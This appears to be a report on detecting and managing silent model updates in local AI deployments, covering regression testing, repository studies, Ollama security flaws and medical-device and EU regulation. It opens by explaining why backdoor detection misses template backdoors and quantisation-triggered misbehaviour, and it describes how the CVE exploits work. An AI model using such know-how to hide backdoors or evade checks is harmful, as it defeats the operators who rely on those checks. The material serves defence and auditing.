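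Detection is therefore useful against fixed trigger phrases trained into the weights, but much less dependable against an attacker who knows the method. It would probably miss most of the tampering described above, since a template backdoor leaves no trace in the weights and a model that misbehaves because of quantisation may need no trigger phrase.

### What an attacker needs

All of these attacks work only if the victim installs something the attacker made or altered. This can happen indirectly, through an honest volunteer's conversion of a tampered original, or through an automatic update, if the attacker has taken over the publisher's account and the office has not pinned its model.

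The experiments show what tampered files can do, but they do not measure how many are in circulation. Researchers built the files, chose the triggers and usually knew what to measure, so a 90% success rate does not mean that someone downloading a model faces a 90% risk. Reports of malicious uploads provide separate evidence about files in circulation.

An office can reduce its exposure by downloading full-precision weights from the original developer and converting them itself. This removes the need to trust a volunteer's weights or template, but the office still has to trust the developer and test the converted file its staff will use.

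## Whether people and statistical tests notice a change

If an office installs a new model without testing it, only the staff could notice that the answers have got worse. Experiments suggest this is a weak safeguard, because people rely on what they learned about the old model.

### How a more accurate AI can lower a team's results

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin. Each worker judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective. Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could either accept it or choose "compute", which was always right but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

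Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average. Workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares, and using the compute option there.

After 75 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new Marvin made mistakes only on objects that the old one had also got wrong, such as small blue squares, and these workers' scores improved. For others, it made mistakes on objects that the old one had judged correctly, and these workers scored lower than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

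A worker who has learned to distrust Marvin on blue squares keeps checking them and accepts everything else. If the new Marvin handles most blue squares well but fails on red circles, the worker checks most of the squares needlessly and loses 16 cents for each circle Marvin gets wrong. Similarly, office staff might have learned that the model misses notice periods in leases but not in supplier contracts. If an update reversed this, they could keep checking the leases and overlook the errors in the supplier contracts.

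Workers in the game saw after every object whether they had been right, so they could learn the new pattern, and their scores eventually settled. Someone who reads a contract summary may not discover until months later that it left out a notice period. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately set high penalties for mistakes. When staff use a model to reword emails, higher accuracy may well be worth a few unfamiliar mistakes.

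Bansal and colleagues also defined a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They measured it for simple classifiers that predict deaths in hospital. A version trained on 5,000 examples predicted better overall than one trained on 200, but for one pair of versions the score was only 40%.

### Judging an update and noticing one

People can misjudge an update even when they know about it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed results from 280 people who watched a software agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered them an updated agent and warned that it might be better or worse. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and chose one.

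The choice of demonstration made a large difference. When the new agent was worse across a set of 18 boards, people who had watched both agents on the board they had just corrected chose the better agent only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who had watched them on the board where their scores differed most chose correctly 73% of the time. Yet the first group gave higher ratings for how well the demonstration showed the effect of their corrections. An administrator who wants staff to judge a new model should show them the contracts on which the two models differ most, because repeating one they have recently corrected may only reassure them.

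People adapt when they choose a new model themselves. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) follows 246 users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests had settled by the end of their time with GPT-3.5, but after the switch it varied about as much as that of new users. Someone whose model is replaced without their knowledge does not have the same reason to experiment.

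Public complaints are also a poor guide to silent changes. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots. They found clear changes in mood around some releases, including a backlash when OpenAI replaced its default model with GPT-5, but these releases were announced. Only 7.6% of model mentions identified the provider, family, generation and size or variant, so a complaint may not show which model its author used.

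A chatbot's behaviour may change with little visible sign. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked a hosted Mistral chatbot the same political questions every day. On day 15 the service moved their account to a new interface, where the main visible difference was a renamed option. The chatbot's comments became about three times as long, and its average confidence in judging presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92. The researchers could measure this because they had kept two weeks of earlier answers for comparison, which an ordinary user would not have had.

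None of these studies concerns a local AI system, and none measures how often people notice an unannounced model change. The experiments with Marvin and the grid also used much simpler systems than a language model. The studies give good reasons not to rely on staff to detect a change, but no estimate of how many changes an office would miss.

### Comparing stored answers

Like the Mistral researchers, an administrator can keep a fixed set of prompts with the old model's answers. Each record should include the sampling settings and everything the model received, such as the system prompt and the full contract. After an update, a script sends the same prompts to the new model.

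Since the wording often changes harmlessly, it is better to score each answer against a requirement, such as whether it gives the correct notice period, and count how many answers change from pass to fail and from fail to pass. An administrator who has kept the old model file as well as its answers can also add new prompts later and run both models on them.

The next step is to decide whether the flips show that the new model is better or worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, there were 60 negative flips and 80 positive ones. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only these two numbers:

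(60 − 80)² ÷ (60 + 80) = 400 ÷ 140 ≈ 2.9

The p-value is about 0.09, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if flips in either direction were equally likely. The new model's gain of two percentage points is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level.

The model's behaviour may still have changed. The test measures only whether the flips favour one model, so 70 in each direction would give a result of zero, however serious the 70 new mistakes were. To judge whether 140 flips is a lot, the administrator needs to know how many occur without an update. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same Llama 3.1 8B weights again, in different software and on different graphics cards. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, which would be 13 to 28 in a test of 1,000. An office should measure this on its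 own machine, where the number may be lower.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which tests only whether the new model is worse. In a test of 300 contracts with 12 negative flips and 3 positive ones, it gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is good evidence of a decline. For a second model with four negative flips and one positive one, the p-value is about 0.19. This model could be just as bad as the first, but five flips are too few to tell. A non-significant result is therefore a weak reason to accept an update, especially after a small test.

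With enough questions, the test can detect very small losses. On about 20,000 questions, it found a statistically significant drop of 0.3 percentage points when Llama 3.3 70B stored some of its intermediate results with fewer bits. It also exposed a software fault when a 4-bit version of the same model scored 18% instead of 57% in vLLM. A spot check in another runtime showed a much smaller drop.

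Combining all the tasks into one test can hide a problem in one of them. For an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the combined p-value was 0.21. A second test, based on the largest drop in any single task and corrected for the number of tasks, gave 0.014. An office that uses its model for both contracts and letters should check each separately, but more tests also produce more false alarms.

### How many prompts are enough

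Some changes affect only a few requests. If a change affects a share f of prompts, a random sample of n prompts misses it completely with probability

(1 − f)^n

The table shows this probability for different sample sizes.

| Prompts tested | Change affects 5% of prompts | Change affects 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | Almost 0% | 5% |

The administrator found the faulty template with 40 old contracts, which were enough because the fault affected more than a quarter of them. The same test would probably miss a problem that affects one contract in a hundred. As a rule of thumb, keeping the risk of missing a change to 5% requires about 3 ÷ f prompts, where f is the fraction of requests the change affects. A change that affects one request in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 prompts.

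The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real requests and that the checks recognise a bad answer. Sending the same 100 prompts ten times still tests only 100 different prompts, but it helps separate a real change from random variation when the model runs at a temperature above 0. Cacioli estimated that three answers per question would give a reliability of 0.90, where 1 means that repeated measurements agree perfectly.

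To save time, Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times, with a little randomness, on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these questions nearly halved the test, but the shorter test missed 356 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit version caused. This may be acceptable for measuring overall quality, but it is less suitable for the contract office, which particularly wants to know if the new model fails on a contract that the old one always got right.

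This kind of sampling can miss a backdoor because the trigger may never appear in ordinary requests. If the trigger phrase occurs in one request in 100,000, a sample of 299 requests has a 99.7% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300,000 requests. A more sensitive comparison of ordinary answers would not reveal an altered chat template either, because the alteration has no effect until the trigger appears.

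### Tests that compare whole distributions of answers

McNemar's test requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs no correct answers. It asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model:

1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to a reference model and to the model under test.
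2. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same token.
3. It calculates the average similarity within each model's answers and between the two models.
4. It combines these averages into a measure of difference: similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between them.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large the measure becomes by chance.

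If two answers from the same model match at 60% of positions, and two answers from different models match at 40%, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. For identical models, the difference should be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected models that were quantised or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical mark in their text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected almost every switch between different models, with the exceptions all within the Llama family. It detected a switch between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time.

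Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial resellers of hosted models and warns that a pass does not certify the model. The test covers only the prompts in the sample.

Newer methods are cheaper and more sensitive because they use the first token of the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" several times and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They average these for each token, repeat this later and measure how far the averages have moved. The method could detect a change in some models after a single step of further training on one example. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's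 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Over more than four months, this method found 37 suspected changes in 189 hosted models, 34 of them in open-weight models. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because the tokenizer had changed. The method usually cannot identify the cause of a change, and it may miss changes that affect only later parts of an answer, such as when the model stops.

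Many services do not reveal token probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two possible first tokens of the reply are almost exactly tied in probability. At a temperature of 0, a busy server sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the server always returns the same token. In 23 days of monitoring, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

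### What is easier on a local machine

These tests exist because users of a hosted model cannot inspect its files. On a local machine, a digest shows at once whether the model file has changed, with no false alarms from random variation. The administrator can also keep the old weights and run both models under the same settings when nobody else is using the server. Users of a hosted model often cannot compare versions after the provider has withdrawn the old one.

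A distribution test can still help detect changes that the digest does not cover, such as a new runtime or graphics driver. It also examines the model in memory rather than the file on disk. A short script could send a few fixed prompts each morning and raise an alarm if the token probabilities have changed, provided the runtime reports them. The search for tied tokens may work poorly on a quiet office machine, because a model that gives the same answer every time produces no visible ties.

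Web pages cannot read the version of Chrome's built-in model. Developers who use the model could store some of its answers and compare them with later ones using Gao and colleagues' test, which needs only text.

All these methods can detect changes that make no difference to anyone's work, so an alarm is a reason to run the office's own tests, but not to reject the model.

### An acceptance test for an update

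An acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that a new model has to pass before staff receive it. For the contract office, it could look like this:

| What to test | Cases | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries | 300 randomly chosen old contracts, plus all that caused problems before | No wrong notice period where the old model was always right, and no significant decline overall |
| Refusals | 50 ordinary requests on sensitive subjects and 20 requests the model should refuse | No request changes from mostly answered to mostly refused, or the reverse |
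| Output format | Every answer that another program has to read | Valid JSON with all the required fields |
| Tool calls | 50 requests, including some that need no tool | The right tool, date and person, and no unnecessary calls |

A significance test suits general quality, where it is normal for a few summaries to get better and a few to get worse. A single new mistake about a notice period is serious enough that someone should read the contract and both summaries. The administrator can estimate how common a problem is from the randomly chosen contracts, but not from the ones that caused trouble before, so the results for the two groups should be counted separately.

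Both models should run with the settings that staff use. At a temperature above 0, each case needs at least three answers from each model. For the 300 random contracts, this means 1,800 summaries, which take ten hours at 20 seconds each. The machine can do this overnight, and a script can check the notice periods against a list. A person then has to read only the flips and a sample of the other summaries, in case the script missed other kinds of mistakes.

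The administrator should write down the limits before seeing any results. They should not keep adjusting the prompt until the model passes, because the final prompt may suit those 300 contracts and few others. Keeping another set of contracts for a final check reduces this risk.

If the new model passes, a small group of staff can use it for two weeks while everyone else keeps the old one. They should know that the model has changed and see examples of where it now does better and worse, since they have to relearn when to trust it. They should also check some of its summaries against the original contracts, because complaints would only reveal errors that people happen to notice.

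Each complaint should include the date and the digest of the model that was running. The administrator can then run the same contract through the old and new models to see whether the update caused the problem. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) similarly links each review of the chatbot app Character AI to the version of the app available at the time.

The office also needs to agree beforehand on what would make it roll back. A single notice period that the new model misses and the old model consistently finds could be enough. Someone in the trial group should have the authority to roll back immediately. The old model file should stay on the machine until the trial is over.

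## What repository studies and reported incidents show

An office can test an update only if it knows about it. A new version number would be the obvious sign, but most models on Hugging Face have no version number in their name, and publishers can replace the weights without changing the name.

### Version numbers and file changes

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined 52,227 language models that were on the site in March 2024. They started with 196,211 and kept those whose base model they could identify. They found a version number in only 3,471 of the names (6.6%). The true share is probably somewhat higher, because they searched for digits after a "v" and so missed numbers written in other ways, such as the 1.1 in "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1".

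The researchers also sorted the parts of 384 of the names by hand into types, such as base model, size, task and date, and found 148 different combinations. The most common, at 18%, was a single invented name such as "ScandiBERT", with no other information. A third of the models had no description page where a publisher could have explained a change.

A version number in a model's name is a poor guide to what changed. In ordinary software, a move from v1 to v2 usually means that something may stop working, while a move to v1.1 means a smaller change. In the models that Ajibode and colleagues compared, major releases averaged 31 changes and minor ones 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. An office therefore can't assume that v1.1 of a model will behave much like v1.0.

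The 40.87% figure in this study's abstract is misleading. It is presented there as the share of weight-file changes that names and documentation failed to reflect, but the results table shows that it is the share of all file changes that were made to weight files (524,419 of 1,282,874, or 40.88%).

To estimate how many changes publishers announced, the researchers divided the 3,471 version labels by the 524,419 changes and got 0.66%. This estimate isn't reliable either, because it divides a number of models by a number of file changes. A publisher who splits the weights into ten files may make ten changes in one update, and a first upload may count as a change even though it replaces nothing. The researchers did show that weight files change often, with an average of about 12 changes in repositories where they changed at all.

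Many publishers create a new repository for each numbered release, so people who download from the old repository keep getting the old version until they choose the new one. Changes within a repository are harder to notice, because anyone who downloads the latest files gets them under the same name.

A later study, *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream* (2025), found that updates on Hugging Face were mostly to documentation, which made up 53.6% of changes in recent models. Ajibode and colleagues had put documentation at 11%, but they counted changed files, while the later study sorted changes by purpose in models that also have a code repository on GitHub. The later study also counts prompt templates as documentation, so some of those updates could affect the answers of users who copy the new template. Changes on the two sites overlapped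 little, so an administrator who follows a model's GitHub page may miss changes to the files on Hugging Face.

Neither study has much information on GGUF files, which most local installations use. GGUF is not among the seven kinds of weight file that Ajibode and colleagues list. By April 2026, Hugging Face had 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and Fogel and colleagues estimate that the format accounts for 89.5% of quantised models on the site. Nobody seems to have measured how often publishers replace these files.

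How much a publisher explains depends largely on its habits. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular GGUF repositories from 61 publishers. Of the 19 description pages that named the llama.cpp release, 18 followed the standard templates of two publishers. An office that wants to know how a model file was made may do best to choose one of the few publishers who routinely record this.

Some repositories also contain code that runs when a user loads the model, so an update can change both the weights and the code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) counted 36,697 such repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of about 2.1 million. Most of the custom models were for generating text.

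### Signatures, scans and malicious uploads

No count of signed model repositories seems to exist. For ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of about 5.9 billion commits. Almost 99% of those signatures used PGP, an older system, and only 0.02% used Sigstore or similar certificates. Developers who sign tend to be more careful about security than most, so these figures are a poor basis for guessing how often volunteers who quantise models sign their work. A commit signature also shows only who recorded a change, which is less than a signature on a finished model and its supporting files would show.

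Scanner results are easier to find but hard to interpret. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, studied 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. In 929 of them they found files in pickle, the format that can contain commands. Hugging Face had results for 8,859 files:

| Hugging Face's label | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |

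The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a Python function attackers also use. Another 685 pickle files had no scan result, and the researchers found nothing malicious in those either. They do not report a similar inspection of the "safe" and "caution" files, so some of these could be malicious.

A "Safe" label can be wrong as well. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious test files in a format called Skops. None of Hugging Face's scanners supported the format, yet the site labelled both files "Safe".

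Qin and colleagues analyse a malicious model uploaded to Hugging Face that contains code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The repository's name refers to the security conference BSidesSF, so the file may have been a demonstration. Their benchmark contains 92 malicious files, but researchers made some of them, so the total is not a count of attacks. They also removed a file that an earlier collection had listed as malicious, because it did nothing harmful when they ran it in isolation.

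None of these studies counts uploads in which someone altered the weights or template to change the model's answers, as researchers have done in laboratory attacks.

A warning about a model does not necessarily stop people from using it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traces 16,977 models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. More than 5,000 open-source code repositories referred to 3,757 of them (22%). The researchers searched 1,156 Python files for recurring ways of using these models, and none of the patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. Their method finds common patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that do check. Some of the flagged models may also be harmless, since Qin and colleagues found many false alarms.

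### When a name leads to a different file

Olares is a platform for running applications and models on one's own hardware. In *Model Consoles*, an undated thread on its forum, a user reported that the publisher deepreinforce had deleted the Q4_K_M file of its model Ornith 1.0 35B from Hugging Face. Olares confirmed the deletion and temporarily withdrew that version from its marketplace. Nobody in the thread knew why the publisher had deleted it. People who had already downloaded the file could still use it. The user asked for a rollback feature and a prompt before each update, and Olares passed the request to its developers.

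This change was easy to notice because new installations stopped working. It could have been less obvious with llama.cpp, which may switch to another quantisation when the Q4_K_M file is missing.

Another user found that a command from Hugging Face downloaded the wrong version of a model. The thread, *Site problem for ollama pull*, is undated, but the model derives from Qwen3.6, which places it in 2026. The repository had "V6" in its name but contained both V5 and V6 of the model, each in the Q8_0 quantisation. Hugging Face lets users open a file and copy a command meant to download it with Ollama, but this command included only the repository's name and "Q8_0", which matched both files.

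Someone who replied to the user compared the manifests for three requests:

| Requested tag | File in the manifest |
|---|---|
| Q8_0 | V5 |
| Full file name of V5 | V5 |
| Full file name of V6 | V6 |

The first two requests returned the same digest and the third returned a different one, so the problem was not just a wrong label on the page. It is unclear from the reply why Hugging Face chose V5. Using the full file name as the tag solves the problem.

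Ollama's digest check would not have caught the mistake, because the manifest contained the correct digest for V5. The installed model would also have had "V6" in its name. A user could notice the error only by reading the manifest, as this one did, or by comparing the digest with that of the V6 file.

A model name can also pass to a different publisher. In 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned that other people can re-register abandoned account names. A program that requests a model by account and model name will then download whatever the new owner uploads under that name. The administrator's start command stays the same, so checking it would not reveal the change. Pinning to a commit hash gives some protection because the new owner's repository would not contain the old commit, so the download would fail.

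### Program updates that change the answers

Updating Ollama does not normally replace a model's weights, but it can still change what users see. Ollama published 28 versions between 24 February and 7 May 2026. This count is based on the many Ollama release notes reproduced in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a proposed change in a US defence software repository, and on two release dates from *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (2026) by Christoph Hartmann, co-founder of the security company Mondoo.

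Ollama introduced Gemma 4 in version 0.20.0, and seven of the next 12 releases changed how the program handles the model's prompts, tool calls or answer format. The release notes for these seven do not tell users to download the model again. An office that had pinned the weights by digest could therefore have got different answers after any of these updates.

Version 0.17.5 fixed a fault that made Qwen 3.5 models repeat themselves. They lacked a presence penalty, a sampling setting that makes a token less likely once it has appeared. According to the release notes, users might also have to download the model again. An administrator who updated only the program could therefore still have had the fault, even though the weights did not cause it.

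Default settings have changed too. Ollama's Modelfile reference gives a default context of 2,048 tokens, but since version 0.15.5 the default has depended on the computer's graphics memory:

| Graphics memory | Default context |
|---|---|
| Less than 24 GiB | 4,096 tokens |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32,768 tokens |
| 48 GiB or more | 262,144 tokens |

Two computers with the same model and the same version of Ollama may therefore take in different amounts of a long contract.

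Ollama announced all these changes in its release notes, but on Windows the program updates itself in the background, so staff may never see the notes. The updater has also failed to move computers from version 0.17.1 to 0.17.4, so users had to download the program again.

### Security flaws in Ollama's updates

On 29 April 2026, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer security team, disclosed two flaws in the updater for Windows. Each has a CVE number, a public identifier for a known security flaw.

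- CVE-2026-42248: the updater did not verify new versions of the program. The routine that should have checked their signature always reported success.
- CVE-2026-42249: the updater used text from the server's reply to decide where to save a file. A malicious reply could put a program in the folder that Windows runs at login.

An attacker who combined the two could install a program that ran at every login, without the user approving anything. The attacker first had to control the reply to Ollama's request for updates, for instance through a hostile Wi-Fi network. Neither CERT Polska nor Hartmann reports that anyone did this.

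The security firm Striga had told Ollama about the flaws on 27 January. Ollama added a fix to its code on 11 May and released it in version 0.23.3. The Windows updater now accepts a new version only if it has a valid signature from Ollama Inc. The release notes list this change as "harden update flows" and do not mention a security flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists no fixed version and was last revised in June. By 21 November Ollama had reached version 0.40.17, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), so an up-to-date installation should have the fix.

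These two flaws affected updates to the program, not to the weights. Ollama downloads models separately, so a nightly "ollama pull" would continue to change the model even if an administrator had turned off automatic program updates. The two kinds of update are not completely independent, though, because an attacker who can run programs on the computer can also replace the model file.

CVE-2026-7020 concerns the transfer of models. According to VulDB's *Ollama v0.20.2 Information Disclosure*, a report submitted in April 2026, one part of Ollama accepts a file already on the disk if it has the right size, without computing its hash. The affected code handles models that Ollama stores as separate tensors, so the flaw does not necessarily affect ordinary GGUF downloads.

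The reported attack uses this gap to steal files. A malicious server sends a manifest in which the "digest" is the path of a private file on the victim's computer. Ollama finds that file, accepts it as part of the model and uploads it when the attacker makes Ollama send the model elsewhere. The same missing check could let a damaged or altered file pass as part of a model if it were the right size, although the report includes no test of this.

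The report calls the flaw critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7020* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as low because the attack is difficult. The attacker also needs access to Ollama's programming interface, which by default accepts connections only from the same computer, according to Hartmann.

A fourth flaw, CVE-2026-7482 or "Bleeding Llama", arose because Ollama did not check the tensor sizes stated in a GGUF file against the amount of data actually present. An attacker could send a file that listed a tensor as having a million numbers but held only a few bytes. When Ollama converted the file, it read on into neighbouring memory and saved what it found there in a new model. The attacker could then have Ollama upload that model, which might contain passwords or other users' conversations.

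| Flaw | What it affects | Versions | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42248 and CVE-2026-42249 | Program updates on Windows | 0.12.10 to 0.23.2 | Fixed in 0.23.3 |
| CVE-2026-7020 | Transfer of some models | Up to 0.20.2 | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-7482 | Reading of GGUF files | Before 0.17.1 | Fixed in 0.17.1 |

As of 30 October, OffSeq (2026) listed no fixed version for CVE-2026-7020. Ollama may have fixed the flaw without saying so, as it did with Bleeding Llama. It released the Bleeding Llama fix on 24 February without a security note, and that flaw had no CVE number until 28 April. During those two months, tools that look up known flaws by CVE number could not warn administrators who still had an older version.

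### Changes that nobody reports

The ordinary mistakes described here all left visible signs: a missing file, the wrong version in a manifest or a model that repeated itself. In the dispute over Chrome's built-in model, the visible sign was a 4-gigabyte file on the disk. If a publisher replaced a model with one that missed slightly more notice periods in contracts, an office might blame the contracts' wording, and nobody would report it. Known incidents therefore don't show how often unnoticed changes happen.

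Public reports also cover attacks more than ordinary mistakes. Security flaws get CVE numbers, but there seems to be no similar register for updates that make a model worse. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise attacks, but little to gain from reporting a faulty chat template. Hartmann's article, for example, includes a section on how Mondoo's product detects the flaws. This is no reason to doubt its account of the Windows flaws, which agrees with CERT Polska's. Ordinary mistakes usually become public only if a user investigates and posts about them.

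Researchers could get a better estimate from the repositories, because Hugging Face keeps earlier commits. They could take a random sample of GGUF repositories, find files that publishers replaced without changing the name, and run the old and new versions on the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such a study. This method would miss deleted repositories and would not show how many offices had installed each version.

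## What rules and official guidance require

Neither US nor EU law has a general rule about replacing a model file. The duties depend on what the system is for and who changes it. For example, the maker of a hospital monitor may need permission to change the model's weights, while a contract office can install a new model without permission.

### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This legal requirement applies to new weights even if the rest of the program stays the same. Since December 2022 the law has also let the FDA approve changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make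 the listed changes without a new application.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. It is final but advisory. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer fixes beforehand.
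- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

According to the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, departing from a plan the agency has authorised would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency can seize such devices or seek an injunction. If an update fails its tests for a reason the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the update.

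The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up undetected. For example, if the plan allows a loss of two percentage points and the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower performance by ten points without failing a test.

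### One update inside the plan and one outside it

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program for intensive care units reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a set margin of the original.

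The FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points, so the new model has to stay above 88%. The manufacturer tests it on 1,500 cases of instability and measures 90.5%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 89% to 92%, so the model passes because the whole interval is above 88%. With only 150 cases, the same result would give an interval from about 86% to 95%, and the model would fail because its true sensitivity might be 88% or lower.

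If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the plan covers the update. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and documents the change, but does not need a new application.

In the second case, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but it can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. Prediction is a new use for the device, and the plan did not mention it or say how to test it. The manufacturer therefore has to apply to the FDA again, even though this update, like the first, replaces only the weights.

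An update that passes can still cause negative flips, where the new model misses patients the old one would have caught. The FDA's list of questions for manufacturers includes whether they will run earlier patients' data through the new model and whether they will tell users about any clinically important differences in the results. Other questions cover how users will see the version when they review a result, whether they can decline an update, and when the manufacturer would roll one back. These are suggestions for what to put in a plan, so the manufacturers of two authorised devices may treat their users quite differently.

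Regulators elsewhere are adopting similar plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance to harmonise these plans for software.

### When another company supplies the model

A change control plan suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model. A plan for another company's language model is harder to write, because the FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, and the manufacturer may not know what the next release will alter.

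In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. It also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

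Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal the consultancy made to the FDA in 2024 to repeat a performance test every night to detect unannounced changes to a cloud provider's model. A manufacturer that ships the model file inside the device has an easier task because it can pin that file.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as certain medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these requirements. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems classified by use and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

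Before selling a high-risk system, its provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A "substantial modification" makes it legally a new system that needs a new assessment. For a replacement of the weights, the test works like this:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the original assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
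2. If not, does the change affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements? If so, it is substantial.
3. Does it alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? That is also enough, even if the system performs as well as before.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applications. The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and the accuracy of its predictions changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends mainly on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly. The European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on this question when the paper appeared in June, so nobody can yet say safely which weight changes need no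 new assessment.

On a local system, the customer rather than the vendor may replace the file. If the retailer's own administrator makes a substantial modification, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes over the duty to assess it. An administrator could give their employer a manufacturer's obligations while doing what they consider routine maintenance. CERRE also finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the original vendor about the change.

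When a changed product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. A change of weights can affect any of the model's answers, so this probably saves little testing.

The test also applies to one system at a time. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first provider updates its model under an agreed plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores unlike those in its own tests and may perform worse, although it has not changed. It is possible that neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

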